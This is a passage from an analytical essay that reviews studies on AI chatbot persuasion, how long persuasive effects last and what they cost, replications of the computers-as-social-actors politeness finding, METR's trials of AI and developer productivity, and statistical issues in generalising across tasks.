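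Each condition's effect is also a noisy estimate. The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition, so chance would shift each effect on signing by around 2 points. The second had about 1,000 per condition, and its published test of the differences between strategies implies that roughly 69% of the variation in signing effects was real. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If half the variation in signing effects were noise, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.5, even with perfect estimates of the effects on attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues correctly report that they found no evidence of a correlation, but 23 imprecise data points can't establish their further claim that the two kinds of effect are uncorrelated.

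The comparison between prompts is better evidence, because it uses larger groups and appears in both experiments. In the first, instructions to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but raised signing by about the same amount as the others (12 points, compared with 13). In the second, the same instructions were among the most effective of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for collecting signatures, at 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the rest. The most effective strategy for collecting signatures, at 23.7 points, was to let the chatbot choose among all the others. The second most effective, at 21.2 points, was to get people to plan exactly when and how they would act.

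The advantage of giving facts therefore didn't carry over to signing. It is less clear whether giving facts works worse than other strategies, since the first experiment found a near tie and the second compared facts mainly with strategies meant to produce action. Still, a campaign that based its instructions on the research on attitudes could easily have chosen the worst of the eight strategies. It would not have lost much, because even that strategy worked, and the best and worst differed by only 7.5 points. The effects on attitudes varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

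An exploratory analysis suggests why the two outcomes differ. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among those who did. Someone who already fully agrees with a petition can't move higher on a rating scale, but may not have signed it yet. A study that measures only attitudes would miss the effect on such people, who are often the ones a campaign most wants to mobilise.

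### Donations and purchases

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who compared AI with elite debaters, also ran an experiment on giving to charity. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

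Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6) and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI (16.6 to 26.0). The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is clear. The researchers also describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect is estimated imprecisely. If the lead is 14.7 pence, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about two to more than ten.

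It's hard to say how much of this would carry over to ordinary fundraising. AppcoUK's figures for its real campaigns (£824,297 from 22,583 donors) work out at £36.50 per donor, whereas participants could give at most £1, which they had only just received. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, and some of their skill may depend on meeting people face to face.

The size of the effect also depends on what the chatbot asks for. In the first petition experiment, the chatbots argued for signing the petition, and AI raised donations to the petition's sponsor by only 4.9% of the bonus. Here the chatbot argued directly for giving, and the effect was more than four times as large, at 21.3%. The models, charities and bonuses also differed, but the research teams overlapped and the participants came from the same survey platform.

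In research on shopping, too, results depended on which outcome was measured. In an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, about 61% of people went along with a chatbot's promotion of sponsored products when it tried to persuade them, and 41% did when it was also instructed to hide this. The researchers had predicted that conversations would also make people value their chosen product more, which they measured by asking people to choose between keeping it and taking cash. They found no significant differences on this measure.

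### What remains after weeks or months

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited all their participants back. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 rated the same issues again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations (median 10). In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still significant.

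The participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0), so the AI's original lead of 14.7 pence had largely or entirely disappeared.

How much this fading matters depends on when people act. A signature on a petition still counts if the signer loses interest the next day, so a campaign that asks for one at the end of the conversation gets the full benefit. If a campaign talks to voters in January about an election in November, very little of the effect would remain when they vote.

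Earlier follow-ups of AI conversations covered shorter periods. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, re-surveyed 3,412 Americans five weeks after an experiment on immigration policy. About half had talked to a chatbot, a quarter had watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case, and the control group had watched an unrelated video. Lin and colleagues re-contacted voters more than a month after their conversations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory each participant believed, and found the drop in belief had not faded two months later.

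| Study | Subject | Time since exposure | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | Immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, video | Immigration policy | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Lin and colleagues | Votes in three countries | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI | UK policies | Median 10 months | 14% |
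| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people | UK policies | Median 10 months | 5% |

### Why the follow-ups disagree

Time is the obvious explanation for the low figures at the bottom of the table, but the effect is unlikely to have declined at a steady rate. An effect that fell to 57% of its initial size in five weeks and kept falling at that rate would be at about 9% after five months and below 1% after ten. The AI's effect was still at 14%, though the confidence interval runs from 3% to 26%. It seems more likely that most of the change in ratings fades quickly and a small part lasts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect which lasts for months is hard to explain by participants saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. That is a reasonable argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't rule out this explanation for the 11 points that disappeared.

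Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found that very different shares of the persuasive effect remained after about the same interval, so time can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from how researchers measure opinion. Chen and colleagues asked three questions about immigration and reported the results both as an average on a five-point scale and as the percentage of people in favour of each policy. The chatbot's effect kept 57% of its size when measured on the scale. When measured by the percentage in favour, it kept 45% on two of the questions and 37% on the third. All these figures come from the same people, asked on the same day about closely related policies. A gap between 57% in one paper and one-third in another is therefore weak evidence that one kind of persuasion lasts longer.

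How long a persuasive effect lasts doesn't seem to depend on whether AI produced it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the video kept almost exactly the same share of their initial effects. In the ten-month follow-up, AI kept a larger share than human persuaders did, but both estimates are imprecise.

The subject probably does affect how long a change of mind lasts. Someone who changes their mind about immigration will keep hearing the other side on the news, whereas someone who stops believing a conspiracy theory because a chatbot answered their particular reasons for it may hear nothing afterwards that revives it. This would explain why the results of Costello and colleagues stand out, but their experiment also differed from the others in its chatbot, its participants and the way it measured belief. To isolate the effect of the subject, researchers would have to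 use the same model to discuss conspiracy theories and policies with people from the same sample, then question everyone again after the same interval.

Short follow-ups of other outcomes don't settle whether effects last. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation with AI could make 400 people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The estimated effect was the same size after two weeks, but the confidence interval is also compatible with a loss of almost half. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants, and the p-value was 0.043 after two outliers were removed. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) followed 2,142 people in the United States, India and Singapore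 who had received help with checking facts. Any advantage from using a chatbot seems to have shrunk within a week, though the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

All these follow-ups cover one conversation or a few. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers have generally assumed the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but build up with repetition. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations with AI sustain or compound its effects. If they do, a ten-month follow-up of one conversation would underestimate the influence of a chatbot that someone uses every day.

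### The cost of getting someone to talk

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. People must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying for it, so they measure only the second. To include both, Chen and colleagues estimated what a campaign would spend for each person it persuaded:

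$$\text{cost per person persuaded} = \frac{\text{cost of one exposure}}{\text{effect in the survey} \times \text{share that survives outside it}}$$

Chen and colleagues put the effect in the survey at 5 percentage points for both the chatbot and the video, which is roughly what remained after five weeks. For the video, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 showings of a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip, or 5 cents per showing. They also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the video's immediate effect would remain a day later in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overrate their ability to judge persuasiveness.

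For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. This produced 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the user said anything at all, so each conversation cost $3.68, including the computing. A second advertisement offered people $1 to take part and brought the cost down to $2.64. The survey platform Prolific was cheaper still, at $2.39. For all three, Chen and colleagues assumed that the whole survey effect would survive. The second and last rows below use their figures for the cost of an exposure but replace their assumption about survival with the experts' median:

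| Method | Cost of one exposure | Share assumed to survive | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Video | $0.05 | 14% | $7 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta with payment | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta without payment | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta without payment | $3.68 | 14% | $526 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per person, "potentially less expensive" than the $100 for a video. But the chatbot's advantage comes entirely from discounting the video's effect by 99% and the chatbot's not at all. A conversation through the unpaid Meta advertisement costs about 74 times as much as a showing of the video, so it is cheaper only if the chatbot keeps a share of its effect more than 74 times as large as the video does, which is impossible if the video keeps 14%. The chatbot's effect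 may well hold up somewhat better, because someone who chooses to talk is at least paying attention. But the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect, since people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than those on Prolific. Even when the advertisement offered money, users said nothing in 59% of conversations.

The calculation also counts someone as a "persuaded voter" if they come to support lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Changing someone's vote is presumably harder, because a vote depends on many issues.

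### Reach against persuasiveness

In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video, so the assumption that the two persuade equally well is now out of date. If the extra effect lasted as well as the rest, the unpaid Meta conversations would cost about $49 per person persuaded instead of $74. If the chatbot had stayed the same but ten times as many people had responded to the advertisement, at the same total price, the cost would have fallen to about $8.

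Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that for digital content in general, the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message that many people see will therefore usually have more total impact than a highly persuasive one that few people see.

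The Meta figures show how much difference this makes. If the unpaid advertisement had reached a million accounts and people had responded at the same rate, about 3,800 would have talked to the chatbot. If each conversation had an effect of 5 points, about 190 of those people would have changed their minds. A million showings of the video would persuade about 500 people if 1% of its effect survives and about 7,000 if 14% does.

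Low exposure limits a company much less when people already use its chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. The developer of such a system, or anyone who gained control of it, would not need to advertise to reach them. But we can't tell from the experiments described here how large the effect would be, because they tested chatbots that argued for one position throughout a conversation about that issue. Someone who asks for help with a tax form and gets one slanted sentence about tax policy is exposed to much less persuasion.

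### Evidence from real elections

Campaigns have already started to use AI in this way. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that before the 2026 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a virtual assistant texted voters whom its operators had identified as undecided and offered to answer questions about the candidate Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but her victory alone doesn't show whether the messages helped. Ordinary political texts, the usual benchmark for such a campaign, have only a small effect on turnout, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026).

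Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a randomised experiment around the California referendums of November 2024. Some voters used BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, while others used an ordinary digital version of the guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the proposals and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or on how they voted. This is another case in which better information didn't visibly change what people did, but it isn't evidence that persuasive chatbots fail, because BallotBot was meant to inform, not persuade.

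No field experiment appears to have randomly assigned unpaid members of the public to a persuasive chatbot and measured the effect on their opinions or votes. The Meta advertisements came closest, but Chen and colleagues used them only to measure how many people would talk to a chatbot. Claims about the effect of AI on elections therefore rely on experiments with paid participants and on guesses about how much of the effect persists outside those experiments.

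A campaign or a university could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. It could wait until people had replied to an invitation, then randomly give them either the persuasive conversation or an unrelated one. Assigning people before inviting them would require an enormous sample, because so few would reply. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, the experiment would need answers from about 3,200 people. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, that many conversations would cost around $12,000, but many people would probably ignore the follow-up survey, which would raise the cost. If the true effect outside a paid survey were only 1 point, the experiment would need 25 times as many people and cost nearly $300,000.

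## Old results tested again on new users and new systems

Even a flawless field experiment on persuasion would test only one chatbot on one population at one time. Researchers have to repeat an experiment to find out whether its result still holds. They have done this for two well-known findings about people and computers, one after almost 30 years and the other after a few months, and both results changed.

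### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, as they do to people. They called this theory Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). *Talking body* recounts that people in the early experiments rated a computer more highly when it was labelled a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers.

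In the best-known experiment, Nass and colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. A desktop computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, displayed the same score to everyone (8 of 12 answers right), and displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the same machine, and ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. The ratings were higher on the same machine, as if the students were being polite to it.

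Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the same script with 132 people at a Dutch university. The figures are average scores on an index of how positive the ratings were:

| Experiment | Participants | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1994) | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication (2022) | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

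The original difference works out at about 1.6 standard deviations, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.6. In the replication it was −0.03, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.3. The replication therefore rules out an effect close to the original size, but not a small one.

Heyselaar attributes this result to the novelty wearing off. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on its own performance was new to them. If this is right, people will stop treating chatbots and robots as social partners once they get used to them. That would contradict Reeves and Nass, who held that the reaction comes from how human brains evolved and that experience makes no difference.

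The novelty explanation is hard to test because nobody measured novelty. Heyselaar counts the voice assistant Alexa and a lost robot from 2016 as novel, and a text-based chatbot from 2003 and robots from 2021 as familiar. Someone who hadn't seen the results might have sorted them differently, since many people in 2003 had never talked to a chatbot. Heyselaar's list of successful replications also includes a 2018 study of smartphones, which were hardly novel by then.

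The original effect may also have been smaller than it appeared. With 10 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect in 1994 had been 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would have produced a significant result only about one time in ten, and the measured effect would then have been at least three times too large. The successes with other devices make it less likely that the finding was due to chance alone, but Heyselaar describes the overall record as mixed.

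Heyselaar raises another possibility, that people were polite in both rooms. Someone who assumes that all computers are connected may think the first machine will have access to what they type on the second. The scores fit this quite well. Both groups gave 5.7, which is close to the old polite score. If people had stopped being polite, both groups might have given about 4.5, as Stanford students did on the other machine. This is only weak evidence, because ratings can differ for many reasons between two countries and three decades.

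The replication also changed both the country and the date, and only a group of American students tested in 2022 would have separated their effects. It is good evidence that students today don't show the large effect with a desktop computer, but it only weakly supports any explanation of why.

Researchers disagree about what the result means for newer technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should still apply to chatbots because they are an emerging technology. *One size fits all* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, and suggests that robots may no longer count as emerging. If researchers decide whether a technology is "emerging" only after seeing how people treat it, no result could count against CASA.

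### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised experiment with 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers were free not to use AI even when it was allowed. When they did use it, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

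Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts did no better. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools that can carry out long stretches of programming by themselves. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more varied projects. The results appeared in a post by METR (2026). Negative figures mean that AI saved time:

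| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later estimate is clearly different from zero, but the change since early 2025 is larger than chance would easily produce. If we treat the first two estimates as independent, the time tasks took with AI, relative to the time without it, fell by about 31%, with an interval from 5% to 50%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first estimate includes six developers who didn't come back.

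Becker and colleagues had warned that their result was not evidence about future models, even in exactly the same setting. The follow-up therefore doesn't contradict their paper, but it does contradict later claims that the 19% is a general fact about programmers and AI.

No one has properly retested the more general finding that people badly misjudge how much AI helps them. METR gives no new comparison of how much developers thought AI sped them up and how much it actually did. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than in early 2025, partly because participants say so, but it concedes that such reports can be quite unreliable. Since developers in the first study misjudged AI's effect on their speed, these reports deserve little weight unless other evidence supports them.

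### Who will work without AI

METR describes its new data as an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One developer compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. Another developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

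An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on 40 of them and adds 10% to the other 60, so the true saving is 14%. If the developer withholds half of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 5%. If they withhold all 40, it will show a 10% slowdown. Suppose a better AI then does each of those 40 tasks in six minutes. The true saving will rise to 30%, but the experiment will still show a 10% slowdown, because all the improvement is in the withheld tasks.

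For this reason METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. That seems right, but it is harder to tell which way other problems biased the estimates. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and some developers produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason people declined.

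The problem had barely existed a few months earlier. Becker and colleagues considered whether heavy use of AI might have kept some developers away from the first study, but nobody had raised this during recruitment. One developer said only afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again for this reason.

### Separating the causes of change

METR's two experiments differed in at least three ways: the AI tools, the developers' experience with such tools, and the people and tasks in the sample. Any of these could have changed the estimate by itself. Looking only at the returning developers partly addresses the difference in sample, because they are the same people, but they still chose whether to return and which tasks to submit.

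The first study provides a little evidence about experience. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The evidence that longer practice helps came from one developer, the only one then known to have more than 50 hours, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and actually had over 100 hours. Including this person's tasks would have reduced the 25% time saving to roughly zero.

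Becker and colleagues point out that developers who use AI a lot may also get worse at working without it. AI would then appear to save more time even if nobody had become faster with it. Similarly, a drop in doctors' unaided detection rate could make AI in colonoscopy look more useful than it was.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how AI affects people's performance. They did so in July and August 2025, as METR was preparing its second experiment. One interviewee said the same people would perform differently in another study six months later because they would be more familiar with language models. Another said researchers often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how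 well people will use it in later years, but a trial run before the release measures how well they use it at the time.

The interviewees also expected a problem with control groups, though a different one from METR's. People in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but in an AI trial anyone with an internet connection can cheat by using AI. Cheating makes AI look less useful than it is, as does refusal to take part. Researchers can detect some cheating by monitoring participants, but they can't monitor people who never signed up.

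The forum post *Cyborg evals* proposes dropping the no-AI control group and comparing users of the current generation of AI with users of the next. Hardly anyone would refuse to take part in such a study. But it would measure only how much a new model adds to the last one, so it can't show whether people would be better off without AI, the comparison that made METR's first result so surprising.

Researchers could better separate the causes by keeping one downloadable model unchanged for years and testing it on a new sample every year, alongside the latest model. If results with the old model changed, the cause would have to be a change in the users or in who volunteered. The difference between the two models' results in the same year would show the effect of the newer system. Researchers could also record how many people declined to take part and why, to judge how far the sample had shifted.

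The politeness replication came fairly close to this design by accident. Heyselaar couldn't obtain the original model of computer but used the same script and questions, so the changes were mainly in the people and what they knew about computers. In METR's follow-up the tools changed as well, so its result is more relevant to someone buying software now but harder to explain.

### Following the same people for weeks

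To see how users change, researchers can follow the same people over time instead of comparing samples from different years. So far, these studies have covered days or weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of a four-week experiment with ChatGPT. The versions differed in whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

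Participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, these changes could be due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Random assignment allows a comparison between voice and text, but not between using a chatbot and not using one.

Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. The instructions required at least five minutes of use a day, so the fact that average use stayed at about five minutes throughout isn't good evidence that the novelty lasted. In an earlier three-week study that Heyselaar describes, people felt less close to a chatbot after each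 conversation.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot that has information about its users affects them differently from one that doesn't. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation.

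If people's view of a chatbot shifts within five days, an experiment with one session measures only first impressions. But the researchers in the five-day study excluded anyone who missed a session, so the results describe people willing to come back every day. Those who found the chatbot tiresome were the most likely to drop out. The study again had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions five times.

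*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), published a few months earlier, assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or, as a control, none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The flattering chatbot made dealing with people seem harder and less satisfying. The control group had no study tasks between the first and last surveys, so it is a better guide to the effect of time passing, though its members could presumably have talked to chatbots on their own.

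Longer studies can also show whether a change lasts beyond the session that produced it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. Participants chose immediately after the conversation, so the result might have reflected only what was freshest in their minds. The researchers therefore ran a month-long study with OpenAI to see whether the preference also shifts with daily use.

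The longer a study runs, the more likely it is that the AI will change before it ends. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had noticed a model refusing far more requests than before, although its name was the same. In the British persuasion experiments, the effects of two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. If an update reaches everyone at once, the groups remain comparable, but the study measures the effect of a changing system. If it reaches some people first, the comparison between groups may be wrong. A short experiment mostly avoids this problem, but it can't show how users change over time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many existing guidelines for trials assume a treatment that stays the same.

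### Whether findings about people expire

Psychologists were already arguing in the 1970s about whether their findings would hold for later generations. In *Social Psychology as History* (1973), Kenneth Gergen claimed that social psychology mostly describes the people of its own time. His two main reasons were that much social behaviour depends on attitudes and habits that change with the culture, and that people who learn about a finding may start to behave differently because of it. Barry Schlenker replied in *Social Psychology and Science* (1974) that Gergen had confused general principles with their expression. For example, what counts as an insult may differ between centuries while the way people react to being insulted stays the same.

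If novelty explains the politeness result, the result supports Gergen's first reason, because people's habits with computers changed and the effect disappeared. His second reason fits neither case well. Few of the Dutch participants can have heard of the original experiment. The developers who returned for METR's second study had probably heard that AI slowed them down in the first. That should have made them more sceptical, but METR found that developers expected more from AI than before.

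Schlenker could say that people are still polite to anything that seems to be a social partner, and that a desktop computer no longer seems like one. Later versions of CASA are similar. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, some researchers now think that people gradually develop separate social habits for dealing with machines. This may be true, but it saves the theory by dropping Reeves and Nass's boldest claim, that everyone reacts this way automatically, regardless of experience. If a theory doesn't specify in advance which machines will get this reaction, no test can disprove it.

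METR's results raise the same difficulty. AI saves time only if the work it does would take the user longer than instructing it, waiting for it and correcting it. In early 2025, developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The principle will surely last, but it is close to arithmetic, and nobody could have used it to predict the 19% slowdown or the later change without measuring how reliable the tools were.

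A claim is more useful if it doesn't depend on a particular model but could still turn out to be false. One example is Becker and colleagues' suggestion that AI helps less on large, mature projects that developers already know well. If they are right, METR's new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, because some of the new developers came from smaller and less mature projects. They appear to have gained less (4% against 18%), but the difference is well within sampling error. The two groups may also have withheld different kinds of tasks from the study, so the result doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

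Munger's argument about temporal validity is mainly about how fast knowledge goes out of date. If knowledge decays faster where the subject changes faster, findings about programming with AI should go out of date sooner than findings about manners. The two retests are consistent with this, since one result changed within months and the other at some point in almost 30 years. But a single retest of a finding can't show how fast it decayed. Heyselaar accepts that the politeness effect may have vanished long before 2022, and experiments every five years would have shown when. The same applies to the apparent decline in people's reluctance to accept AI, which rests on comparisons between different studies.

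METR's trouble with recruitment means that some of these retests should be done soon. In 2030, someone measuring how AI has changed the work of programmers, radiologists or translators will need to know how they worked without it. If most people in these jobs refuse to work without AI by then, or have forgotten how, the only usable figures will be those researchers collected earlier.

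## What statistics a general claim requires

Researchers rarely repeat an experiment often enough to find out where its result holds. A single experiment can still support a fairly general claim, but only if it samples tasks as well as people and measures something that can be compared across studies.

### Issues and tasks as a sample

Psychologists normally treat their participants as a random sample, and their statistical tests allow for the different answers other people would have given. They seldom do the same for the stimuli participants respond to, such as words, photographs, political issues or X-rays. Herbert Clark pointed out this problem in language research in 1973. Judd, Westfall and Kenny still described it as pervasive and largely ignored in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). As the psychologist Wolsiefer explains, an analysis that ignores variation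 between stimuli supports conclusions about new participants only if they see the same stimuli.

Suppose that a chatbot argues for a fuel tax with 500 people, and that another 500 form the control group. Individual ratings have a standard deviation σ of 25 points, and the chatbot's true effect varies between issues with a standard deviation τ of 3 points. If each group has *n* people spread over *k* issues, the standard error for issues in general is

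$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{k}}$$

| Issues | People per group | Standard error, these issues only | Standard error, issues in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Doubling the number of people barely lowers the figure in the last column, and with one issue no number of people could bring it below 3. Spreading the same people over ten issues nearly halves it.

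If the chatbot's average effect across all issues were zero, an ordinary 5% significance test on one issue would find an effect 36% of the time. With 5,000 people per group, it would do so 75% of the time. The effect on the fuel tax would usually be real, but the researchers would be wrong to generalise it to political issues. Testing more people on the same issue would make them more confident without correcting this error. They couldn't detect it from their data, because estimating how much effects vary between issues requires more than one issue. Even ten issues give only a rough estimate. If the effects on ten issues had a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval for the true value would run from about 2.1 to 5.5, even with no other source of error.

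In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) argues that psychologists clearly mean to generalise over stimuli, tasks and research sites but rarely model them as random effects, which can greatly increase false positives. His main example is a replication project in which dozens of laboratories tested whether describing a bank robber makes people worse at recognising him. The laboratories all used the same video, so the project gave strong evidence about the effect for that robber but much weaker evidence about the effect of describing faces in general.

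In a published reply, *There Is No Generalizability Crisis*, Lakens and two colleagues object that nobody can sample from the full set of tasks that might represent an abstract concept, because nobody can define that set. They think psychologists should test theories by trying to refute them. This is a good defence of some single-task experiments. If a theory predicts that explanations always reduce overreliance, one task in which they increase it is enough to refute the theory. But the defence doesn't work for claims about a typical or average effect, because those claims are about a whole group of tasks.

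Researchers can at least avoid choosing the tasks themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on AI systems' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, took 30 tasks from an earlier study and gave each participant ten at random. The researchers say this committed them in advance to a broad set of tasks, instead of ones that suited the effect they were looking for. Most of the tasks originally came from leading experts in behavioural and experimental economics. The results should therefore apply to decisions that economists care about, but those may differ a good deal from the decisions people discuss with chatbots.

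The test cases in a study are a sample, as the participants are. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, five very experienced radiologists read 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. The confidence interval for their accuracy on these mammograms reflects differences between the radiologists but not the choice of mammograms, so it understates the uncertainty about mammograms in general.

### Finding out what changes an effect

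Testing a moderator takes many more people than testing an average effect. Suppose the researchers in the fuel tax experiment want to know whether the chatbot persuades younger people more than older people. Each age group contains half of the participants, so the standard error of its effect is about 1.4 times as large as for the whole sample. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the standard error by about 1.4 again, doubling it overall, so the researchers need four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same rule of thumb. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, they need 16 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting it.

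Researchers sometimes avoid this comparison by testing each group separately. In the fuel tax experiment, an effect of 9 points among younger people would be clearly significant and an effect of 4 points among older people would not. That would not show that the chatbot persuades only younger people, because the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 3.2 and could easily be due to chance. Under the guidelines, researchers should test the difference itself.

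Adding participants doesn't help much if the moderator is a feature of the issue. Suppose five of ten issues are economic and five are moral. Even with unlimited participants, the difference between the two kinds of issue would have to be at least about 6 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Meta-analyses have the same limitation, with studies in place of issues. This is why the analysis that fitted three moderators to 12 persuasion estimates showed so little.

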